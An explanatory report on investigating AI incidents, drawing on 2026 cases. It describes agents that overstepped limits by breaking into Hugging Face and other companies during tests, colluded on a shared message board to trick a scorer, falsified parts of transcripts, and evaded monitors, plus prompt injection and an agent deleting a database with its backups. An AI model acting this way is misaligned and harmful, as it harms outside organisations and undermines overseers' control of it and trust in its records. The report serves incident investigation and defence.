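# The cost of forensic root-cause analysis after AI incidents and who should bear it

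## What an investigation of an AI incident has to find out

Forensic root-cause analysis of an AI incident seeks to establish why an AI system caused harm or overstepped limits set by its developer or user. Engineers at the company usually do it, sometimes with outside researchers or public authorities, using whatever records and software survive. The methods come largely from fields such as aviation and healthcare, where investigators trace an accident back through a series of conditions that began well before anything visibly went wrong. The practice is new in AI and can be expensive. Investigators may need complete logs, the exact version of the model, a working copy of the environment in which it ran and a way to search its training data. The developer normally holds all of these and decides whether to keep them, even though they may reflect badly on it.

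Who should pay to investigate AI incidents, and whether developers should have to preserve the evidence, became practical questions in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. By the end of September a US Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on attacks by AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes, told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed these systems do.

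### Incidents, causes and attribution

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm, came close to causing it, or clearly broke limits set by its developer or user. Official definitions are often narrower. The OECD counts only events that led to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes near harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that most of those written for policy require realised harm. California's law on advanced AI is a partial exception, since it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one has been harmed. The difference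 matters because a near miss can have the same cause as a disaster, and a rule that requires harm leaves the near miss unexamined.

A root cause is a condition behind the immediate trigger that made the incident possible and would let it happen again if nobody changed it. A contributing factor made the incident more likely or worse but wasn't enough to cause it alone. Serious incidents tend to have several contributing factors, and which of them counts as the root cause depends partly on what investigators are trying to prevent.

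Attribution means establishing which model, component, decision or party a cause belongs to. Legal blame is a separate question, which a court may decide on other grounds. Even the most basic attribution can take time. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had been inside part of its infrastructure. According to the blog of Elcomsoft, a forensic software company, Hugging Face did not then know which model had driven the agent or who had operated it. OpenAI supplied both answers five days later.

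### The technical terms

The systems in both cases run on large language models. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Two checkpoints of the same model can behave very differently, so an investigator has to know which one was running during the incident. Apollo Research pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack arose well before the models involved had reached their final form. Tests of the finished checkpoint therefore could not have caught it.

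Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model scores well by fooling the grader, training makes that more likely too.

An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Scaffolding is ordinary program code that gives the model its instructions and the results of its actions, and passes its commands to the tools. A transcript is the record of one run's instructions, reasoning text, actions and results. The reasoning text, which the model writes before it acts, is called chain of thought. Investigators rely heavily on it, although it may leave out or misstate some of what drives the action. An artifact is anything an investigator may need that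 people can keep or lose, such as logs, weights or training data.

### The two cases of summer 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their refusals to help with cyberattacks deliberately switched off. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that the company called its highly persistent internal model. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. A flaw in the benchmark made some tasks impossible to complete as specified, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were mostly those given such tasks.

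From the evening of 8 July, agents left messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used it as an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, many of them about tricking the automated scorer. On 11 July agents began targeting Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early reports described a theft of answers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

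After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three intrusions by Claude, which it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth, from January. In September it published a longer assessment of all four. They all happened during capture-the-flag exercises, a standard type of test in which the player has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the exercises.

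Four different models were involved, in seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped once its reasoning reached the conclusion that the target was real.
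- An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task.

The outline of these events is fairly settled, but their causes are less certain. In July Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between a model's behaviour and what its developer intends. By September it had changed its mind and thought that the models had interpreted the evidence selectively, in favour of carrying on. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

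Outside experts disagreed in a similar way. Mitchell, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, objected to the phrase "going rogue". Mitchell argued that people had built agents to find security holes and placed them in flawed or permissive environments, and the agents had then done what people asked. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, was more struck by how often agents from several developers had taken routes their operators had not authorised. I think a test can be badly built and a model also disposed to exploit it, but the two problems need different fixes.

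*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses a simple example to show why the right fix depends on the cause. An agent takes a destructive action, which looks the same in the log whether the model was confused or deliberately working against the user. If it was confused, a filter that holds destructive commands until the user approves them should be enough. If it was working against the user, it will find a way around the filter, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

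### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a framework for sorting out such possibilities. It draws on accident research on human error, particularly an aviation scheme that traces a crash from the unsafe act back through the surrounding conditions and supervision to the organisation. The version for AI agents has three categories.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same wherever people use it: its training data and feedback, learning methods, scaffolding, and system prompt (the developer's default instructions). Some of these are easy to trace. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. Other factors are much harder to trace. When an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o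 flatter its users, the company could offer only a hypothesis, that several changes that each looked beneficial had together caused the problem.

Contextual factors are specific to the incident. The task may be ambiguous or conflict with other instructions, a tool may be broken or give the agent more power than it needs, and the information the agent reads may be wrong or malicious. A common example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

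An agent's cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. They use these labels to describe visible flaws in the agent's output and to suggest what to test next, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind.

To decide between these causes, investigators need three kinds of information. The first is activity logs, which should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the reasoning text. The second is system documentation and access, which means design records, a history of changes and, for serious cases, a way to run the same version of the model. The third is information about what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it and what state it was in. The reasoning text and the record of actions are relevant to all three categories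 of cause, while change histories are relevant only to system factors. An outsider with only a transcript can therefore learn a lot about the last step in the chain of causes but little about the training behind it.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the contextual factors included an open internet connection, a prompt denying that the connection existed, and no statement of which systems were in bounds. The fictional company's documents also told employees to install a software package that did not exist, which the model exploited. The system factors included Anthropic's decision to run the model without the cyber safeguards used in its released products, and a tendency from training to interpret evidence in favour of finishing the task. Anthropic searched the training data for the source of that tendency and found no single root cause.

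On the cognitive side, the model's observation worked and its execution was excellent, but its understanding failed. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then took genuine security certificates and a calendar date in 2026 as signs of a staged environment. When Anthropic re-ran the model with stronger hints that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. This points to a problem with decision-making as well, because better evidence should have fixed the behaviour if misunderstanding were the only cause.

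Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended, so there is a good case for calling the misconfiguration the root cause. But sealing them removes only one opportunity for the model to act this way, and its tendency to do so remains in the weights. An investigator who stopped at the network settings would find a real cause but miss that tendency, which could lead to another incident in the next badly configured system.

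Unlike aviation's scheme, the framework has no separate level for the organisation. Its three categories for AI agents therefore give no separate place to a misunderstanding between two companies, or to the fact that neither was watching the test logs in real time. Sidhu and colleagues partly fill this gap by asking developers to preserve organisational records too, such as who approved a change and which risks they had assumed they could ignore. The framework also mostly follows one agent through one task, but in the Hugging Face attack each message was one agent's output and another agent's context, so the causes run between transcripts as well as within them.

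### The questions METR wants answered

METR published its own list of questions on 28 July 2026, a date given on METR's *Updates* page, one week after OpenAI's disclosure. As The Decoder reported it, a thorough investigation would cover the scope and character of the misbehaviour:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop over the course of the incident?
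- Did the agent take active steps to deceive people?
- Did different instances of the model collude?
- Would the agent have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances?

It would also look for the root cause:

- Can investigators trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that strengthened it?
- Did it emerge suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned countermeasures reliably deal with the root causes?

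Much of this restates the three-factor framework, but two of the questions go beyond it and are hard to answer. The first is whether an agent would have done something worse. Logs record only what happened, so someone has to test the model in altered situations. The second is whether a remedy will work, which requires understanding both the cause and the remedy, then testing the remedy against the cause. METR accepts that an investigation of this scope could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early inquiries to give the public the basic facts sooner.

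METR's own work on the Hugging Face attack was the narrower kind. It could describe in detail how the agents organised themselves and what reasons they gave, but its agreed scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's planned remedies. METR therefore answered far more of the first list than the second in its August report.

### What public collections of incidents contain

Few incidents get even that much attention. For most, the lasting public record is a database entry. The AI Incident Database, which held about 1,360 incidents in 2026, collects them from news articles and public submissions and uses a leaderboard to encourage contributors. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor also collects incidents from news media, and uses AI to summarize and categorize them.

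One of the monitor's entries on the Claude intrusions, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, attributes them to misconfigured test environments, counts three affected organisations and places everything between April and July. This roughly matches Anthropic's July account and omits the January incident and the later change of explanation. The entry also classifies the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although the system was breaking into companies. Another entry, OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), merges the Claude incidents with the Hugging Face attack, so anyone counting entries would count the same events twice.

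Better editing would reduce duplicates, but it would not reveal causes. Reporters mostly learn what victims and companies choose to disclose, which rarely includes the reasoning text, the system's design or its change history. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could suggest possible causes in all three of their categories from the public advisories, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, or had distinguished them and followed them anyway.

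METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its bounds) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involve both. None of the cases involved effective steps to disable monitoring or erase logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all if developers had applied it.

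A collection like this can reveal patterns, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. This pattern gave investigators of the Hugging Face attack a sensible first hypothesis, since the attack began with agents stuck on impossible tasks. They could not learn from it which part of training had produced the behaviour.

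The 44 cases are also weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, or of which company has the worst models. Of the 24 that METR took from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. The imbalance may only reflect how much each company publishes. Another 18 come from METR's own tests. Its staff quickly reviewed more than a hundred instances of cheating and picked the most interesting. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

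*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searches open sources for real cases of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of an AI system's developers or users. It looks for real cases because laboratory tests may show behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. Such searches can help establish that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, which is worth knowing before anyone pays to investigate its cause.

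Methods for working out a cause from a record are still underdeveloped. In their review of causal analysis for single incidents, Sidhu and colleagues cite the framework for agents and an experiment with fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could have produced it. The experiment used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports, so its results can only be as good as those reports. The AI Incident Database has a scheme for labelling technical causes as "known" or "potential", but nobody has applied any one classification scheme to the whole database. Official reporting forms also differ. On the European Commission's form, reporters at first give only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leave definitive root causes to a final report. On the OECD's form, they state from the outset whether the AI system was a direct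 cause or a contributing factor, which they may not be in a position to know.

### Choosing which incidents to investigate

Nobody can give every incident weeks of expert attention. There were several more candidates for investigation in August 2026 alone. TechTarget reported that a Meta model had breached an outside company's systems during a cybersecurity test, that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had left its test environment to look up answers. METR proposes that companies log all such events systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. Deciding what counts as serious is difficult, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of sorting AI incidents and no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

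Most legal definitions measure severity by actual harm, which depends partly on luck. The internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack of its own accord, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually carried on. METR's severity scale avoids this problem by grading conduct. Its four tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and they run from conduct within the task's bounds, through subversion of routine monitoring, to resistance against an active human investigation. An incident high on that scale deserves scrutiny even if nobody was hurt, because the next one may go unnoticed.

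US policy has been slow to address cases of this kind. *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response* (Whitford, 2026) identified a gap in the US response to serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk. Both of the summer's main cases arose in testing.

Decisions about how thoroughly to investigate an incident should depend on more than its severity. A moderately harmful incident with two plausible explanations, each requiring a different remedy, may be more useful to investigate than a worse one whose cause is clear. Similar behaviour in several developers' models is another reason to investigate further, since it suggests a cause in shared training methods that one company's fix won't remove. There is also more reason to investigate a model that is still in use than one that is not.

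Anthropic partly followed this logic. It examined three of its incidents closely but gave the fourth only a preliminary assessment, partly because it had found that one late and partly because it involved an early checkpoint of an older model, trained on a significantly different mix of environments. METR is to examine all four. The fourth could still be examined about seven months after it happened because Anthropic still had the transcripts.

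## Securing the evidence before it is lost

Anthropic still had the transcripts of its January incident because it generally stores transcripts of its benchmark tests. Other evidence disappears much sooner. A computer loses the contents of its memory when it powers off, and an agent's files disappear when its container, the disposable workspace it runs in, resets. So the first job in an investigation is to copy whatever will disappear soonest, often before anyone knows what kind of incident it is.

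Digital forensics has long had procedures for securing evidence, including a guide from the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 27037. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that these procedures need extending for AI because they don't describe weights, checkpoints, prompts or records of tool use in any detail. In their running example, a financial advisory firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and, after several weeks, makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults, a prompt injection, an update to the model or a weak check on the transaction tool.

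Each explanation requires different evidence to test, and no one party has all of it. The firm has the logs and the document store, the model's provider has the weights and training data, and a regulator may have only the assistant's outputs. Providers have no standard way to hand over their part. If the firm secures its logs but nobody alerts the provider, the evidence about training and updates may be gone by the time anyone asks for it.

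### The first hours, in order

Responders have to stop the system without wiping it. They can pause the agent's machine and cut its network connection, which keeps both the memory and the disk. Killing the agent's process loses the memory, and deleting the container loses the disk as well. Automatic clean-up is a particular danger because software that runs agents at scale often deletes finished containers and restarts crashed ones.

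Processes that an agent started may keep running after the agent is stopped. METR traced one message in the Hugging Face attack to a script that an agent had left running. The script posted the message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended, and METR couldn't be sure whether the agent was still running then.

The next step is to copy volatile state, meaning anything that exists only while the system runs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's rule is to take the most volatile evidence within reach first. On the agent's computer, this means the running programs, the open network connections and anything held only in memory, such as encryption keys. The files on disk can wait a little longer.

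The model also has volatile state. As it processes text, it computes activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, and stores some results in a key-value cache to avoid repeating the work for every new word. Copying this cache is rarely worthwhile, because anyone with the same weights and the exact text can recompute it, apart from small numerical differences between machines, and the text is much smaller. If a large model uses 0.4 MB of cache per token (a word or part of a word), an agent with 500,000 tokens of context has a 200 GB cache but only about 2 MB of text.

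The record has to contain the exact text the model received. Scaffolding often trims or summarises a long history before passing it to the model, so a log of everything that happened may differ from the model's input when it acted.

Freezing the logs means suspending their automatic deletion and copying them somewhere safe. Losey warns in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that relevant records may be spread across the model's environment, cloud infrastructure, package systems, outside platforms and the defenders' own tools. Some of these systems belong to other companies, so responders need to contact those companies early.

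Logs are hard to interpret without a record of the setup that produced them. Responders should note the exact checkpoint, the prompts, the versions of the scaffolding and tools, the agent's permissions, which safeguards were on, and the sampling settings. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The temperature setting controls how often it picks less likely tokens. If investigators re-run the model at the wrong temperature, they may misjudge how typical the action was.

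The state of an agent's tools at the time of an incident also matters. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer support agent that gives generic advice whenever a rate limit prevents it from looking up the customer's orders. Someone who tested it a week later, when the limit no longer applied, would find nothing wrong.

A company that rents a model over the internet may be unable to establish which version it was using, because providers can update a model without telling customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list proof of the version as an open problem. The only evidence the customer can save about the model is its inputs and outputs, their times, and whatever version label the provider reports.

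Roughly in the order in which they disappear, the main artifacts are:

| Artifact | Question it answers | How quickly it disappears | What is lost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, running programs and open connections on the agent's computer | What was the agent doing when it stopped? | At shutdown | Unfinished actions and keys held only in memory |
| Exact text given to the model at each step | What did the model have to go on? | At the next step, unless logged | The means to tell a misreading from missing information |
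| Files in the agent's container | What did the agent build or change? | At a reset or the end of the run | Programs and data that the transcript only mentions |
| Documents and shared stores the agent read | Did someone else, or another agent, steer it? | Whenever anyone edits them | Evidence of prompt injection or coordination |
| Prompts, sampling settings, tool versions, permissions | Did the setup contribute? | At the next update | The ability to recreate the conditions |
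| Network, tool and access logs | Did the recorded actions really happen, and when? | Often within days or weeks | An independent check on the transcript |
| Transcripts | What did the agent do, and what reasons did it give? | Depends on company policy | Most of the account of the agent's behaviour |
| Alerts, approvals and staff messages | What did people know, and when? | Depends on company policy | Causes that lie in the organisation |
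| Training checkpoints, training data and grading records | When and why did the behaviour arise? | Often during training, as developers free up space | The trail from the behaviour back to its source |
| Weights of the model that ran | Would the model do it again, or do worse? | When the developer deletes the checkpoint | Any further test of the model |

### When the fix destroys the evidence

An ongoing attack can harm more people every hour, so responders want to cut off access, rebuild machines and restore service. Rebuilding the machines erases the data on them. Rolling back to an earlier model removes the only running instance of the combination of weights, prompt and tools that failed, unless someone saves it first.

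OpenAI faced this problem twice in July. Late on 4 July, its agents' activity brought down Artifactory, the software store they were using as a message board. OpenAI reports that responders took the store offline the next day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt version online on 6 July. According to METR's report, which relies on what OpenAI told it, the switch erased every message on the old board.

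Both can be true if the live service lost its messages and a copy of the old disk survived. OpenAI has since dated the first post on the old board to 17:06 UTC on 12 May, so some record of it evidently exists. But METR saw only one transcript from before the switch.

Preserving the storage made little difference at the time, because the leaders of the incident response did not yet understand what the message board was. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new board. Someone has to examine preserved evidence before declaring an incident over.

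The second response began in earnest on 20 July. Within hours, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the whole cluster. But they preserved the files that agents had stored in an account on an outside platform, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same incident. They would probably have worked this out anyway, because Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname during its investigation, but the preserved files prompted the conversation.

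Leaving evidence in place can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Responders should copy such material to secure storage, then remove the original and revoke any credentials in it.

To contain the attack, Hugging Face closed the vulnerability, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Much of its later account depends on evidence from a computer it didn't own. The agents had launched the attack from a third party's sandbox, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from there while stopping the intrusion. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's explanation of how it matched these logs with those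 from its own platform to reconstruct the attack. If the sandbox's owner had deleted it before Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs, the company would have had only its own.

Containment can also preserve evidence but put it out of investigators' reach. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research models involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main one. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, began re-encrypting them and removed the other available copies. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant that METR couldn't query that model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. A developer could avoid this by setting up an isolated environment where investigators can run a sealed copy.

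In most incidents, responders can reduce the conflict between stopping the incident and preserving evidence by doing things in the right order. Cutting network access and revoking credentials destroys little evidence, so they can do that immediately, then copy the memory and disks, and then rebuild. If an attack is spreading faster than they can copy, they should accept the loss and write down what they destroyed, so that later investigators don't mistake a gap in the record for a period when nothing happened.

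### Gaps in the Hugging Face record

METR had over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they gave only approximate start and end times for each run and no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them, mainly from moments when an agent saw the real time. Hundreds of agents were acting at once, so without reliable times it can be hard to tell which agent discovered a technique and which ones copied it. Software can record a timestamp as each action happens, using only a few bytes.

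Container resets also erased part of the record, which METR estimates at 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state too, and one agent later puzzled over messages it did not remember sending. Some other transcripts broke off early. Overall, METR thinks it had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

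That is enough to describe what most of the agents did, but it is less reliable for rare behaviour, especially since METR saw weak signs that some resets resulted from the agents' own interference with their machines. If so, the missing activity is not a random sample and may include some of what investigators most wanted to see.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. By then agents had gained administrator permissions on the system that held it. METR saw no successful attempt to delete or edit messages and thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but it couldn't rule this out. An earlier copy would have left less room for doubt, but on 13 July OpenAI did not know it had anything to copy. Only routine backups can help in that situation, because they run whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

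METR also could not explain why a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. It suspects that an outside process killed them. Logs from the software that starts and stops agents are the natural place to check this, but METR could only request data from OpenAI's infrastructure, not access it directly.

### Keeping records out of the system's reach

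METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it found were small and obvious, though it acknowledged it might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts may refer to different logs. An outsider would need a separate record of the same actions to be sure.

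Agents can destroy records without trying to conceal anything, and backups are of little use if the same agent has permission to delete them. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) cites an AI Incident Database entry about a Claude Code agent that reportedly deleted an organisation's production database along with the snapshots saved for recovering it.

The best protection is to send each log entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but won't change or delete old ones. Neither the agent's machine nor any credential the agent might obtain should be able to override this restriction. It also helps to record each action on the agent's machine, on the network and at the destination, because a false entry in one log will conflict with the others. Losey notes that the agents themselves realised that the name on a message did not prove who had posted it,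 so the logging system should assign each agent an identifier that the agent cannot choose or change.

Cryptography can make later alterations visible. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each log entry also depends on the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

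Changing entry 50 therefore changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. Anyone who has kept a separate copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the change. In 1997, Bellare and Yee wrote about protecting audit logs from later forgery, and several recent proposals apply similar ideas to AI. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records, anchored on a blockchain, for agents that carry out long tasks. *HANSARD* (2026) sets out an architecture for observing multi-agent systems as they run and preparing for an investigation.

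A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was recorded. If the agent's machine supplies false information, the chain will preserve it, so logs from independent sources are still necessary.

Fingerprints are also useful for the chain of custody, the record of who has handled a piece of evidence and what they did with it. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), which deals with models that run on a user's own computer, tells investigators to record every step from copying the evidence to the final analysis. For each file, they should note the source, time, method and person responsible, and take a fingerprint immediately. They then store the original and work on duplicates, updating the record whenever someone transfers, decrypts or redacts a copy. They should fingerprint weights before encryption, because re-encrypting a file, as OpenAI did with its checkpoints, changes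 the fingerprint of the encrypted version.

A custody record is particularly valuable when the company under investigation supplies the evidence. OpenAI assured METR that its transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. If someone outside the company had held fingerprints of the files from the day of collection, METR could have checked that nobody had changed the files since.

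The copies need protection because they may contain working credentials and personal information. Hugging Face analysed the attack with a model on its own infrastructure, partly so that the stolen credentials would not leave its systems. Losey recommends preserving this kind of AI analysis too, including the model's configuration and the data it reviewed, since a court may want to know how investigators reached their conclusions.

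### What it costs to store

A model's final weights are cheap to store. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, take up 2,000 GB. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing them costs $40 a month.

A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger. In one common arrangement, it holds the 2-byte weights, a more precise 4-byte copy of them and two 4-byte running averages that the training algorithm uses. That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB per checkpoint. Storing a hundred of these takes 1,400 TB and costs $28,000 a month, or $336,000 a year.

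Logs are much smaller, even in very large investigations. Losey reports that OpenAI's involved more than seven billion logs. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts to find its four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. With assumed sizes for each item and the same storage price, the comparison looks like this:

| What is stored | Assumed size of each item | Total | Cost per month |
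|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 transcripts, as in METR's investigation | 20 MB (5 million tokens) | 26 GB | $0.52 |
| Weights of one model | 2 TB | 2 TB | $40 |
| 7 billion log entries | 1 KB | 7 TB | $140 |
| Container disks of 1,200 agents | 20 GB | 24 TB | $480 |
| 481 million transcripts | 100 KB | 48 TB | $960 |
| 100 full training checkpoints | 14 TB | 1,400 TB | $28,000 |

Even large errors in these assumptions would not change the ranking much. The seven billion log entries would have to average 200 KB each to take up as much space as the checkpoints. Second copies, encryption and secure access would add to all of these figures, but storage cost is still a weak excuse for a company that trains frontier models to delete logs or the weights of a model involved in an incident.

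Training checkpoints are the only item whose storage cost could affect what a developer keeps. The developer can avoid most of that cost by keeping only the 2-byte weights from each checkpoint, which reduces a hundred checkpoints to 200 TB and $4,000 a month. Investigators could still test the model at each stage to see when a behaviour appeared, but they couldn't resume training from that point to find out what produced it. Keeping every tenth checkpoint in full and only the weights of the rest would cost about $6,400 a month. The developer has to choose during training, before it knows which part of the run an investigator will ask about.

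## Who investigates, and on what terms

An investigator sees only the evidence that the terms of the inquiry allow, however much the developer keeps. After the incidents of summer 2026, the developers largely set those terms. OpenAI and Anthropic first investigated their own models, then invited METR to investigate too. The alternatives are a lawsuit, in which an injured party can demand evidence through a court, and a public investigation with legal powers, as happens after a plane crash. These arrangements differ most in who can require an answer and who decides what is made public.

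### When the developer investigates itself

A developer's own staff can start investigating within hours and don't have to ask another company for the training data. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The scan found nothing else as bad as the four known incidents. No outside investigator has reported a search that broad.

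A company can also publish findings that embarrass it. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation and released the whole Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its interpretation. It disclosed that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. But readers must take much of the rest on trust, including the result of a search in which an Anthropic model reviewed the conduct of Anthropic models.

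Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own 37-page report contained no code and none of the agents' messages, although OpenAI staff had shown some of these at a security conference three weeks earlier. OpenAI also omitted the prompt it had given the agents and did not respond when Forlini asked about it. Hugging Face's report was shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems.

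The prompt matters because it can help show whether an incident resulted from a vague instruction or one the agent ignored. METR provided some of the missing detail, reporting that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified vulnerability and warned that an agent would fail if it used another approach.

Lawyers can give a company further reason to put little of what it finds in writing. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that after data breaches, lawyers often directed the forensic work and discouraged investigators from writing down their findings, in case an opponent obtained them in court. A company that expects lawsuits over an AI incident may likewise want a thorough investigation without a written report.

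### What OpenAI agreed with METR

OpenAI and METR reached their agreement on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Three investigators arrived that evening: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for a total of six days. METR took no fee but accepted free computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

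The agreement covered seven questions. Six were about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning, and resembled the more basic questions on METR's own list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The request was reasonable, since the impossible tasks clearly did contribute, but it was also the question most likely to place some of the cause outside the company.

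OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything METR read came from 7 July or later. This excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR also agreed not to examine several other subjects:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
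- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security breach had gone
- whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

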